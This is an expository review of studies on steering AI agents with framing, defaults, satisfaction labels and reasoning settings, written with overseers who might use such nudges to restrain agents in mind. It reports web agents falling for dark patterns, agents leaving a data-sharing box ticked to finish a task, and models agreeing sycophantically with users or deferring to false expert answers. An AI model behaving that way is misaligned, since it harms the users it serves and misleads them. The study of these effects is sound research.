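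In *Integrating Machine Behavior into Human Subject Experiments*, Engel, Grossmann and Ockenfels (2023) tested framing with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The researchers kept the payoffs the same but described the game in different words. When models played each other, the wording had strong effects, similar to those expected from earlier experiments with people. Play changed when a model faced a person.

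A much larger test found an even stronger effect. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models from 11 families an imaginary vote between options A and B. Those who pick A always survive, but those who pick B survive only if enough others do the same. One prompt begins with the individual and states that anyone who chooses A will survive. The other describes what happens to the group, including that everyone survives if more than half choose B. The models chose B in 4.3% of runs with the first prompt and 68.8% with the second.

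All 11 families moved in the same direction, but by very different amounts. The three Mistral models went from choosing B 0% of the time to 100%, the 14 Claude models from 0% to 71%, and the 18 GPT models from 9% to 71%. The three DeepSeek models rose only from 25% to 35%.

Wang and Zhang describe the two prompts as logically equivalent, which is nearly true, but the first states outright that anyone who picks A will survive. The second states only that those who chose B will die if A wins, so a reader has to infer that A is safe. Some of the 64-point difference could therefore come from models that missed this inference.

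The rest could also be a rational response to the change of wording. The right choice depends on what others will do, and if everybody reads a description that emphasises surviving together, a player can reasonably expect more of them to choose B. The same argument applies to the prisoner's dilemma if a player cares about treating a cooperative partner fairly. Neither experiment isolates framing as cleanly as the disease problem, where nobody else's choice matters.

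Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, avoid this complication. They asked seven models for advice on high-stakes decisions and stated the same probability either as a chance of success or as the matching chance of failure. The type of advice changed in 32.4% of matched prompt sets. This was more than the variation from repeating the same question, and it persisted when they paraphrased the questions. Most changes were to or from an uncertain answer rather than direct reversals. Converting the probabilities to a standard form before the model saw them removed much of the effect.

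These results are probably the best available guide to how framing in a policy document could affect agents. Suppose a company writes "review stops one request in ten" instead of "nine in ten requests pass review". Judging by these results, an agent would usually respond the same way to both, sometimes become more or less hesitant, and rarely reverse its decision. But the models in this experiment were giving advice, and an agent with tools and a task to finish may respond differently.

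*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* cites a comparison of 20 models in which the framing of risky choices affected conversational models but not models built for step-by-step reasoning. A framing effect found across many model families may therefore be absent from the reasoning models that companies choose for difficult work.

### Which is easier to predict

The direction of a framing effect is easier to predict than that of a position effect. When a description makes one option sound cooperative or safe, most models seem to move towards it, as people do. Position effects show no such pattern, and an overseer cannot predict from a model's maker or generation which position it will favour. Jev's reversal shows that the direction of a framing effect still needs testing, and the gap between the Mistral and DeepSeek models shows that its size is also hard to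 predict. An explicit endorsement, such as the "Overall Pick" badge, looks more dependable than framing or position, but it works by telling the agent which option is good.

Another disadvantage of using order to restrain an agent is that its effects are largest when the options are nearly identical. Order stopped affecting GPT-5.4-nano's choices once one tool clearly couldn't do the job. An agent under pressure to finish a task will seldom treat a harmful shortcut and a safe but slower alternative as nearly identical, so listing the safe tool in the favoured position would probably achieve very little.

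## Does more reasoning make agents harder to steer?

A shopper who keeps the preselected milk may never have compared it with the alternative. If nudges work by exploiting such quick judgement, an agent that reasons before it acts should resist them.

### Quick and slow thinking

The expectation that more reasoning makes agents harder to steer comes from dual-process theory, which Kahneman popularized. It distinguishes fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, effortful thinking (System 2). In a standard example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Finding the right answer, five cents, takes a little effort.

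In 2013, Hansen and Jespersen used the same distinction to classify nudges. Type 1 nudges act on automatic thinking. Defaults are the usual example, since keeping one takes no thought. Type 2 nudges give people something to think about, such as a note on what other customers liked, and work only if they take it in. More deliberation should therefore weaken a default, but it could make the note more effective.

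Halimeh and colleagues apply the theory to agents through the reasoning setting, which controls how much step-by-step text a model may write before it acts. They treat disabled reasoning as the counterpart of System 1 and a high setting as that of System 2. They limit the analogy to behaviour and don't suggest that a language model contains two systems.

As a check that the reasoning setting made a difference, six models counted letters in "raspberry" and in invented words such as "waspbewwy", which no model could have memorised. Accuracy rose from 80% without reasoning to 99% with it. GPT-5.4 miscounted the w's in "waspbewwy" in all 100 attempts without reasoning and counted them correctly in all 100 with it.

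The two Claude models counted correctly every time at both settings, because they usually spelled the word out in their visible answers even with reasoning turned off. A model may still work step by step in its visible answer when reasoning is off, so for Claude, the shopping experiment may compare some reasoning with more reasoning.

### The grocery shop

In the shop, the agent works for a user who is planning a meal for friends and still needs tomatoes, bananas, bread, coffee beans, milk and pasta. Each category shows two products side by side, each with a picture and a short description. The user asks the agent to learn about the products and select its preferred one in each category. The agent can change its selections on a summary page before confirming the purchase.

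Halimeh and colleagues ran 600 agents on each of the six models, half with reasoning disabled and half with it set to high. A third of the agents shopped without a nudge. Another third found one product in each category already selected, and the rest saw one product in each category labeled as having the highest customer satisfaction. The 3,600 agents made 21,600 choices.

The nudges favoured one set of products for half of the agents and the other set for the other half. An agent that ignored them would therefore end up with the nudged product about half of the time on average, even if it had strong preferences. These are the estimated rates for all six models together:

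| Condition | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | about 50% | about 50% |
| Default | 92% | 86% |
| Satisfaction label | 96% | 98% |

High reasoning weakened the default and strengthened the label, but both nudges remained very strong at both settings. In 100 choices, agents with high reasoning rejected the default about 14 times instead of 8, and the label about 2 times instead of 4. The changes look larger when expressed as odds. High reasoning halved the odds of keeping the default and raised the odds of following the label by about 70%.

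### One model accounts for most of the change

The results for individual models are less uniform. Each cell in the table gives the rate without reasoning, then with high reasoning. The label figures for the two Gemini models are calculated from the study's published coefficients.

| Model | Default | Satisfaction label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84% → 73% | 99.7% → 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89% → 88% | 91% → 99% |
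| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% → 48% | 98% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93% → 88% | 83% → 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% → 90% | 100% → 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% → 99% | 97% → almost 100% |

The pooled rate in the default column fell from 92% to 86%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash accounts for almost two thirds of the decline. With high reasoning, it kept the default 48% of the time, which is what an agent that ignored the default would do. GPT-5.4 also changed noticeably, but the other four models changed by five points or less.

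Most of the increase for the label comes from GPT-5.4-mini. Several other models were already so close to 100% that they had no room to rise, and GPT-5.4 fell very slightly.

Halimeh and colleagues also compared the three flagship models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) with the three smaller ones. Averaged over both reasoning settings, a default multiplied the odds of choosing a product by 4.64 for the flagships and 15.94 for the small models. This would raise a 50% chance of choosing the product to about 82% and 94%, respectively. The label multiplied the odds by 107.57 for the flagships and 17.59 for the small models, which would raise the same 50% chance to about 99% and 95%.

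Halimeh and colleagues call this pattern tentative because the study wasn't designed to test the effect of size and had only three models per group. If the pattern holds, when a company moves its agents from a small model to a flagship, its defaults will work less well, but a cue that gives a reason will work at least as well as before.

### People in the same shop

The shop comes from *Who can be nudged?* (Ingendahl, Hummel and colleagues, 2021), which ran two experiments with 1,561 German consumers in total. Converted from log-odds, the results imply that a typical participant chose the preselected product 62% of the time in the first experiment and 61% in the second. For a product labelled as having the highest customer recommendation rate, the figures were 58% and 62%. When the same product had both nudges, the rate was about 70%.

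These nudges therefore moved people by about 10 points from an even split, compared with 36 to 48 points for agents. The comparison is rough because the labels differed slightly and the human study had no group without a nudge. People also have tastes in coffee and bread that may outweigh a label, and they would not receive the products they chose in the experiment.

Ingendahl and colleagues also tested whether deliberation changes how well nudges work. In the second experiment, they told half the participants that they would have to explain their choices in writing and that experts would rate their arguments. These participants spent an average of 181 seconds in the shop, compared with 148 for the others, and wrote explanations twice as long, but the nudges worked just as well on them. In the first experiment, people who enjoy demanding thought were slightly less likely to keep the default,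 but the second experiment didn't confirm this.

The study that supplied the shop gives little support to the idea that defaults work because people don't think hard about their choices. Ingendahl and colleagues suggest that some people take a default as a recommendation, in which case thinking harder wouldn't necessarily make them reject it. But 33 extra seconds is a milder intervention than switching a model's reasoning on or off, so a larger effect in agents is not surprising.

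### Agents that choose without writing

If reasoning protects agents against defaults, models that can't reason in text should be especially easy to steer with them. In *Nudging Decision Models*, Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026) ran the shop experiment with three decision models, which take in a description of the situation and a list of options, and return a probability for each option without writing anything. Developers call these "System One models", after the theory. The three were Jev, the model from the gain-loss experiment described earlier, Microsoft's Decision-1 and Liquid AI's d1.

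At each step, browser software sent the model the text of the page, the actions so far and a list of everything it could click. The software then carried out the option with the highest probability. Each model completed 600 runs, with these results:

| Model | No nudge | Default | Satisfaction label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 47% | 99.9% | 82% |
| Decision-1 | 49% | 97.5% | 75% |
| d1 | 48% | 99.4% | 96% |

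All three models kept nearly every default and followed the label less often, as dual-process theory predicts for System 1. But the language models with reasoning disabled, which were also supposed to represent System 1, followed the label more often than the default (96% against 92%). The reasoning setting alone therefore can't explain why language models respond so strongly to the label. Small differences between the two studies' figures mean little, because the task text and software differed slightly.

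Decision models may keep defaults for a more mechanical reason. When every category already has a selected product, the agent can go straight to the summary page. If the software always carries out the most probable action, the agent will do so even when the model only slightly favours moving on over switching products.

Decision models are likely to spread because they are cheap. A run took 5.8 seconds on average and cost about a tenth of a cent. Kaltenpoth and colleagues estimate that decision models are 8 to 19 times faster than language models and 60 to 280 times cheaper. In a shop like this one, either an overseer or the shop's owner could steer them very reliably with a default.

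### More reasoning in the basket game

Reasoning had a clearer effect in the basket game, where players pay to uncover prizes before choosing a basket. Cherep, Maes and Singh varied the reasoning setting for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. At its minimal setting, GPT-5 chose the default 99% of the time. The rate fell as reasoning increased, and at the medium setting all three models chose the default less often than people, who did so 88% of the time. The default was usually a good basket, so choosing it less often isn't clearly an improvement.

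The random suggestions are a better test, since always following them earns no more than picking blindly. GPT-5 chose the basket suggested at the start 64% of the time with minimal reasoning and 60% with low reasoning, compared with 35% for people. With medium reasoning, its rate was still above the human rate, but chance could explain the difference. As reasoning increased, GPT-5 also became less likely to start with a discounted prize of lower value, while Gemini 2.5 Pro became more likely to do so. Starting there is sometimes sensible, however.

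Cherep and co-authors estimate that in the default games, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much at the low reasoning setting as at the minimal one, and about 100 times as much at the medium setting. At the low setting it wrote roughly 200 to 500 tokens of reasoning at each step, and a game can take up to 12 steps. In the games with suggestions, moving from the minimal to the low setting brought an improvement of only four points, at nearly 30 times the cost if costs were similar to those in the default games.

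Whether the added cost matters depends on how many choices an agent makes. For an agent that makes thousands of small decisions a day, the researchers put it at hundreds or thousands of dollars a month. An overseer worried about a few dangerous actions could spend a hundred times more on each with little effect on the total bill. A nudge can also raise costs without changing the choice. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much with a default present as without one, perhaps because it used the extra reasoning to evaluate the offer.

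### When reasoning has something to find

In both experiments, reasoning weakened the effect of defaults. It also weakened the effect of suggestions in the basket game, but it strengthened the effect of the label in the shop. The most likely explanation is that the basket game has a best answer that an agent can work towards, while the shop mostly doesn't.

If a suggestion reveals eight prizes worth one point each, the basket is only about three points better than average. An agent that calculates this can see that it should look at the more valuable prizes instead, and more reasoning gives it more chances to do the calculation.

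An agent can't make such a calculation when choosing between two packets of pasta. Ingendahl and colleagues chose products that people liked about equally, and Halimeh and colleagues used the same materials. An agent can compare the descriptions at length and still find little difference between the products except the label, so more reasoning may make it follow the label more reliably.

The preselected product comes with no stated reason, and the user has asked the agent to learn about the products and choose one. An agent that reasons through this request has some grounds for reconsidering a selection it didn't make. On this account, reasoning moves agents towards choices they can justify, which a nudge may or may not favour.

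Nobody has tested this explanation directly. The two experiments used different models, interfaces and cues (a suggestion in one, a satisfaction label in the other). But *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) also suggests that reasoning does little to remove bias on questions without a checkable answer. Kraishan gave seven models 30 management scenarios covering six biases. Each scenario came in two versions that differed only in a feature that shouldn't affect the decision. No model's bias fell reliably as it reasoned more.

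One of the six biases was anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. All seven models showed it in the same direction as people, and it persisted at the highest amounts of reasoning. Asking the models to repeat every number in the question before answering reduced anchoring by roughly a tenth, on all five anchoring scenarios, but five are too few to rule out chance. The framing effect ran opposite to the human one in the scenarios tested, which is another reason to test a framing before relying on its direction.

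Kraishan also found that the limit set on reasoning can be a poor guide to how much a model reasons. GPT-5.1 wrote about 117 tokens of reasoning whether the limit was 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 often exceeded the lowest limit. A company that raises the limit to protect an agent from nudges may therefore get no more reasoning than before, and should check how many tokens the model used.

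Reasoning can even make an arbitrary preference stronger. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that telling four models to explain their reasoning before choosing at least tripled the estimated position bias in three of them. In the fourth, the bias reversed direction and also grew. The written reasoning may have justified a choice that position had already influenced, instead of correcting it. These models have only 8 or 9 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the large models that companies use as agents.

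### Is following the label a mistake?

A satisfaction label gives shoppers useful information. If the two kinds of pasta look equally good and one has happier customers, a sensible shopper buys that one. By this argument, the rise from 96% to 98% could show that reasoning improved the agents' choices.

When nothing else separates two products, the best policy is to follow even a weak label every time. Suppose the labelled product is the better one 60% of the time. A shopper who always follows the label gets the better product 60% of the time, while one who follows it in a random 60% of cases gets the better product 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). So if an agent follows a label nearly 100% of the time, that doesn't mean it trusts the label completely.

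This objection is right about the grocery shop. The researchers assigned the labels arbitrarily, but an agent couldn't have known that, and choosing the labelled pasta didn't harm the user. The lower rate among people isn't evidence of better judgement either, since they may have preferred the other product.

The grocery shop is a good test of how easily a cue can change an agent's choice when little else is at stake. To measure judgement, an experiment must vary how much the cue is worth, as the basket game does. In the shop, a researcher could put the satisfaction label on an egg pasta after the user has mentioned a vegan guest. If reasoning improves judgement, agents set to high reasoning should reject that label more often than agents set to none.

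The closest existing test is less favourable to reasoning. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) gave web agents 700 tasks on pages with dark patterns, which are designs meant to trick users into something they don't want. For example, the user wants a bouquet and the site adds a vase to the order. For most of the agents, the designs worked in more than 70% of tasks, compared with 31% for people. The agents completed almost every task on versions of the generated pages without the tricks, so the tasks weren't too hard for them.

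Claims about what other customers were doing or liked were among the most effective dark patterns. They worked on the agents 60% to 94% of the time, depending on the agent, but on people only 18% of the time. Following these claims went against the user's clear goal, so sensible use of information can't explain the agents' behaviour. Cuvin and colleagues also found that dark patterns overall became more effective as models grew larger and reasoned more.

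That finding covers several kinds of trick, including hidden charges and obstacles to cancelling, so it doesn't show that reasoning increased the influence of popularity claims in particular. But it is evidence that reasoning won't always make agents reject a bad cue when the user's goal gives them reason to. The basket game may have been unusually favourable to reasoning, because the agent could calculate the value of everything in it and had no reason to suspect that the page was deceptive.

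These results suggest that an overseer who sets a safe default should also give a true reason for it, such as "This tool is preselected because it keeps a backup." A reasoning agent can weigh that reason, whereas a preselection without one may lose its effect, as it did with Gemini 3.5 Flash. It is uncertain whether adding a reason would help, and Montero-Porras and colleagues, who ran the most detailed study of how wording changes a default's effect, tested their models with reasoning switched off.

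## Does a default survive a change of wording, and why does it work at all?

An overseer who has tested a safe default needs it to keep working after someone edits the sentence around it or replaces the model. A good explanation of why defaults work on a system that has no reason to save effort would show which edits matter.

### Two games and four sentences

Montero-Porras and colleagues studied the wording of defaults with two four-player games. In the resource game, each player takes up to 30 tokens from a shared pool, and a token is worth less as the group takes more. If all four players take 11 tokens each, each earns about 13 points. Each earns 9 points if they all take 18 and nothing if they all take 23, and at 26 each loses about 8. Eleven is close to the best amount for the group, and 18 is close to the Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own amount.

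The researchers tested pre-filled amounts of 0, 11, 18, 23, 26 and 30. They included 26 because no analysis of the game recommends it, so a model that answers 26 is probably just following the default.

In the contribution game, each player has 50 units of money in a private account and pays between 0 and 30 into a public one. If the group pays in at least 60, everyone keeps what is left in their private account. Otherwise, everyone loses 90% of it. An equal share of the 60 is 15, and the defaults were 0, 15 and 30.

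Seven models played: Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 9B and four GPT models (GPT-5.1 and the full-size, mini and nano versions of GPT-5.4). Each made one choice, with no earlier rounds and no information about the other players. The prompt told the model to make the choice it most preferred and to return only a number. The prompt then stated the default, as in "Your extraction this round: 18", followed by one of four sentences about it.

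For models that write numbers digit by digit, the researchers calculated the probability of an answer such as 23 by multiplying the probability that the answer starts with 2 by the probability that 3 comes next. They calculated each default's net pull by subtracting an option's probability with no default from its probability when it is the default. For example, a rise from 0.10 to 0.75 is a net pull of 0.65.

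### What rewording does

The table shows the average net pull of each sentence, using 18 as the example number.

| Sentence after the pre-filled number | Resource game | Contribution game |
|---|---|---|
| "This value is pre-selected for you; you can change it if you want." | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| "The value 18 has been pre-filled; you may keep it or choose another." | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| "A value of 18 is shown by default; select whatever number you prefer." | 0.42 | 0.15 |
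| "The system suggests 18; choose your preferred number." | 0.70 | 0.32 |

Defaults had the weakest average pull in both games when paired with the permissive sentence ("select whatever number you prefer"). In the resource game, it weakened good defaults as well as bad ones. Compared with the neutral first sentence, "The system suggests" strengthened the pull in the resource game but weakened it in the contribution game. According to the paper's introduction, instructive wording strengthens defaults in both games, but the paper's figures contradict this.

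These averages hide large differences between models. The next table gives the probability that each model took exactly 26 tokens when 26 was the default. It leaves out GPT-5.4-mini, which has no usable result for two of the sentences.

| Model | "pre-selected for you" | "has been pre-filled" | "whatever number you prefer" | "The system suggests" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
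| GPT-5.4 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Qwen went from never taking 26 to taking it nine times in ten, though both sentences left it free to choose. The default of 26 had no effect on Llama under any wording. But when the default was 18, Llama took it with a probability of 0.99 or more under three of the sentences and 0.00 under the permissive one. The permissive sentence had the opposite effect on GPT-5.4-nano, which was more than twice as likely to take 26 with that sentence as with the neutral one.

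The model clearly matters at least as much as the wording in determining how strongly a default pulls, although Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that wording is the main factor. In the first table, the gap between the strongest and weakest wordings is 0.29 in the resource game and 0.28 in the contribution game. When each model's results are averaged over the four wordings, the gaps between models are 0.45 and 0.63. In the contribution game, the default had no pull on Gemma under any wording. Some of the wider gap between models is to be expected, because there are seven models and only four wordings.

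Their other conclusion, that susceptibility depends on the combination of model and prompt, is much better supported. It also depends on the game. With the neutral sentence, GPT-5.4 had an average pull of 0.63 in the resource game and 0.04 in the contribution game, while Llama had 0.35 and 0.97. An overseer who tested GPT-5.4 only in the contribution game might wrongly conclude that defaults don't affect it.

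### Fewer options, and options the model already prefers

In another version of the games, the models could answer only 0, 15 or 30. Defaults influenced their answers less with these three options than with all 31. Montero-Porras and colleagues suggest that there are stronger reasons for choosing each of the three, so pre-filling one shifts less probability to it.

Part of the difference could be arithmetic. If a model already chooses an option with probability 0.80, the net pull toward that option can be at most 0.20. The average baseline probability is about 0.03 with 31 options and 0.33 with three, so an average option can gain at most 0.97 in the larger set and 0.67 in the smaller one.

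The same problem affects the finding that defaults pull harder when they conflict with the model's own choice. With all 31 options and the neutral sentence, defaults that conflicted with the model's preference had an average pull of 0.58 in the resource game and 0.50 in the contribution game, while defaults that matched it averaged 0.25 in both. A difference like this can appear even if both kinds of default are equally strong. Suppose a default always closes half of the gap between an option's baseline probability and 1. A conflicting default would then raise an option from 0.10 to 0.55, a net pull of 0.45, while a matching default would raise one from 0.80 to 0.90, a net pull of 0.10.

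Dividing net pull by the available room would remove this distortion, but the paper doesn't do this. The figures for matching defaults are also weak evidence, because each model contributes only one. The researchers labelled a default as matching if it was the model's favourite among the defaults they tested, which may not be its favourite number overall. GPT-5.4's supposed favourite in the resource game was 30, which had a net pull of 0.95, so its baseline probability was at most 0.05. Llama's supposed favourite in the contribution game had a net pull of 1.00, so the model almost never chose it unprompted. Without these two cases, the averages for matching defaults fall to 0.13 and 0.09. Those averages are consistent with the options having little room to rise, but also with models really resisting agreeable defaults less often than they followed disagreeable ones.

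Whatever the reason for the average difference, a default made GPT-5.1 almost certain to take 26 tokens, an amount that would lose money if everyone took it.

### How far the games reach

The models answered once, with reasoning turned off. In a matching experiment with people, the default was removed and its effect faded over later rounds, but nobody knows whether the same would happen with models. The study also required models whose probabilities were accessible, which excluded Claude and Gemini.

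In the human experiment, people making the first choice without a default took 14.4 tokens on average. A default of 11 moved that average 44% of the way to 11, and a default of 23 moved it 63% of the way to 23. The models moved 110% of the way to 11 on average, overshooting it, and 59% of the way to 23. So the cooperative default of 11 affected the models more than it affected people, while the selfish default of 23 affected both about equally.

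### Recommendation, instruction or anchor

Defaults seem to work on people through endorsement, ease and endowment, the three channels introduced earlier. Endorsement is the easiest to apply to a language model, because the model only has to treat a default as information about what someone recommends.

Models do respond to who supposedly made a recommendation. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models 900 yes-or-no questions on reading comprehension, reasoning and ethics. They added a line saying that a group of friends, human experts or other language models had all given the same answer, which was randomly chosen to be right half the time. When a wrong answer was attributed to nine experts, the models gave it on 36.5% of the reading questions, compared with 16.0% when it was attributed to nine other models. On the ethics questions, the figures were 64% and 39%.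 Friends had about as much influence as other models.

The reading questions came with a passage containing the relevant facts, and the models got only 10% to 12% of them wrong when the prompt didn't include a group's answer. So the word "experts" made them miss many questions they would otherwise have got right. Deferring to nine experts can be reasonable, but the result shows that the models are more likely to adopt the same answer when the prompt credits it to a trusted source.

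Other evidence suggests the source matters less. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which a user's plain statement of opinion reliably made models agree, and adding a claim that the user was an expert had almost no further effect. Both findings may hold, because a user who claims expertise is a different source from nine outside experts.

The wording results partly fit the endorsement explanation. The permissive sentence names no source for the number and invites any answer, and it had the weakest average pull. But "has been pre-filled" names no source either, and in the resource game it pulled as strongly as "The system suggests". In the contribution game, the sentence naming the system had a weaker pull than the neutral one. One possible reason is that "suggests" makes clear that the number is optional, whereas "pre-selected for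 you" sounds more settled.

A related explanation is sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with what a user appears to want. In the largest recent test, *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) put 20 personal decisions to 106 models. In one, the user is naming a cat and asks "Is Luna the better choice?" Adding "I've settled on Luna" before the question raised agreement by 24 percentage points on average, and raised it in 105 of the 106 models. Each option was presented in turn as the user's favourite, so a model's bias toward certain names can't explain the result.

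Parikh's results suggest that a more confident sentence doesn't make a default stronger, even if the default acts like a stated preference. "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" drew more agreement than "Luna is the better choice, right?" in 103 models, by an average of 27 points. Some of that gap arises because a model can agree that Luna might be better without thinking that she is. But the gap was still about 21 points when Parikh asked whether to "go with" Luna, which makes that reading less likely. An overseer who makes a default sound more insistent could therefore weaken it.

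*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that a stated opinion affects a model's internal state early and then biases the answer it retrieves. Disabling a set of attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the text, greatly reduced the model's agreement with that opinion and left factual accuracy mostly intact. A challenge such as "Are you sure?" acted through a different set of heads. Repeating the experiment with a pre-filled number would help show whether a model processes a default as an opinion.

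The default may also work because models follow instructions. Developers train models to do what a prompt asks, and "Your extraction this round: 18" could pass for an order or a decision already made. The permissive sentence would then weaken the default because it asks the model for its own preference. But "The system suggests 18" also ends by asking for the model's preferred number, and its effect was much stronger. Montero-Porras and colleagues leave open whether instruction-following or something else causes the effect.

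They also mention anchoring. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) confirm in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* that irrelevant numbers shift the answers of small Qwen and Llama models, and find that high and low anchors act through much the same internal pathways. But anchoring should draw many answers near the default rather than exactly onto it, and in the resource game several models put nearly all their probability on the exact number. The number was also the same in all four sentences, so anchoring alone can't explain why their effects differed so much.

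### Does an agent save itself effort?

Defaults can work on models without saving them any effort, since the pull reached as high as 1.00 in the number games, where writing "18" is no more work than writing "23". On a web page, however, keeping a default usually saves a click, and in the basket game used by Cherep and colleagues, accepting the default also saved a search.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested six web agents, each on a site where a box to share the user's information was ticked by default. Four left it ticked, and the other two stopped to ask the user for confirmation. The written reasoning of two of the four shows that they had noticed the box, and one wrote that it was "already checked, so I don't need to interact with that one". The researchers concluded that agents put finishing the task ahead of protecting the user whenever protection takes extra steps. Only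 a third of the people working alone in the same study unticked the box, though each task had about a dozen participants.

The agent's explanation supports the idea that it left the box ticked because that was easier, but it also supports a simpler reading. The agent may have assumed the box was supposed to be ticked, and so misunderstood what the user wanted rather than avoided work. One website and a few runs aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

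Developers might unintentionally train agents to save steps. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) reports that agents settled on an option in fewer steps when the page had features such as discount badges. It suggests that common training methods reward a model for finishing in as few steps as possible, so the agent stops at the first choice it can justify. This could plausibly explain why an agent acts as if it were lazy, but the study didn't test the effects of training.

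*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) found that agents often act when no action is needed, which suggests that they don't have a general preference for doing less. Given a report of a bug that didn't exist, GPT-5.4-mini left the code unchanged in 62% of cases with low reasoning effort and 66% with the highest, a difference small enough to be chance. Changing the prompt helped more than extra reasoning did, and the study concludes that agents need to be told that doing nothing is an acceptable result.

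Moral advice shows the reverse tendency. According to *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, models usually endorsed inaction over action in moral dilemmas, and did so more often than people. Most models were also biased towards answering "no", so they gave opposite advice when asked whether to refrain instead of whether to act.

So models don't always leave things as they are. The coding agents did too much because they had been asked for a repair, and the web agents left the box alone because they could finish the task without changing it. Both groups seem to have done whatever looked like completing the request, which isn't the same as saving effort. A proper test of ease would keep the default and the wording the same and vary only the number of steps needed to change the default.

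Such tests are rare even for people. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) found no effect of how easy it is to opt out in their meta-analysis, *When and why defaults influence decisions*, but warn that few of the studies varied this much. Governments sometimes vary it a lot. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box, and later required a notarised statement.

### Attachment to what is already there

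The endowment effect is the tendency of people to ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. Psychologists usually explain it by loss aversion, meaning that giving something up feels worse than never having had it. If models kept defaults for this reason, they should also show the endowment effect in other settings.

The evidence so far is noisy, but it mostly points against the idea that models value something more because they have it. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, on several standard tasks from behavioural economics. The model showed little loss aversion, and its endowment effect was reversed, meaning it asked less to sell an item than it offered to buy one. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) put agents from four model families in auctions where the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item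 is worth to them. The agents already bid too little, and they underbid by about a quarter more when the prompt gave them an initial sum and described payments as coming out of it. The researchers had expected loss aversion to have the opposite effect.

Models hold on to their own earlier answers. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism …* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a given city. They then told it what another model had supposedly answered and let it choose again. In some runs its first answer stayed visible, and in others they replaced it with "xx". The model changed its mind 13% of the time when it could see its first answer and 33% of the time when it couldn't. When the other model disagreed, the rates were 39% and 85%.

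The model was still using the question, not simply copying the visible answer. The researchers gave it an easy question, which of two numbers was even, and in some runs presented a wrong answer as the model's own. It corrected that answer about 75% of the time, but changed its real answers only 9% of the time. So the visible answer had the most influence when the question gave no clear reason to reject it.

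This looks more like attachment than anything in the auctions, but it concerns an answer that the model treats as its own, whereas someone else chooses a default. A sentence such as "Your extraction this round: 18" may blur that difference, because the model could read it as a record of its own move. Comparing it with "Another player's extraction this round: 18" would show how much that matters.

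### What the explanations predict

Suppose a company's purchasing agent fills in a form that sets its own spending limit, and the company pre-fills $200. The five explanations make different predictions about which changes to the form would matter:

| If the default works through | The agent should |
|---|---|
| Endorsement | keep $200 more often if the form credits the figure to the finance team than if it credits a vendor |
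| Instruction-following | keep it more often as the sentence comes closer to an order |
| Anchoring | often choose nearby amounts, such as $190 or $220, whoever proposed the figure |
| Ease | keep it more often if changing it takes five clicks instead of one |
| Endowment | keep it more often if the form describes $200 as the limit already in force |

The explanations can all be partly true, and how much each contributes could differ between models. The evidence so far best supports endorsement in a broad sense, meaning that the model treats the default as a sign of what the person who set the task wants. If so, it would make sense to name whoever set the default, but in the contribution game a sentence that named a source worked less well than one that didn't.

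### From one model version to the next

The wording study allows a small test of whether a default's effect is stable across two models from the same developer, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. With the neutral sentence, their average pulls in the resource game were similar, at 0.55 and 0.63, but GPT-5.1 took the default of 26 with a probability of 0.98 and GPT-5.4 with a probability of 0.27. A company that upgraded from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 and used that default would have seen a large drop in how often the model took it, even though the average pull barely changed.

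Parikh's record is much longer, covering about four years of releases. He compared the neutral question "Is Luna the better choice?" with "Luna is the better choice, right?" Older models mostly agreed a little more when the user added "right?", but newer ones agreed less. The added "right?" raised agreement by 4 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 7 for Claude 3 Haiku, but lowered it by 28 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 39 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Five of the six model families he followed switched from agreeing more to agreeing less, and the exception was DeepSeek.

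The direction of this effect reversed between 2023 and 2026. The newer models still agreed more when the user stated a preference without "right?", and they still gave way to a tentative "maybe?", so they haven't simply learned to resist pressure from users. Parikh suggests that developers may have trained them on requests phrased much like his test, which would have taught them to resist that particular phrasing.

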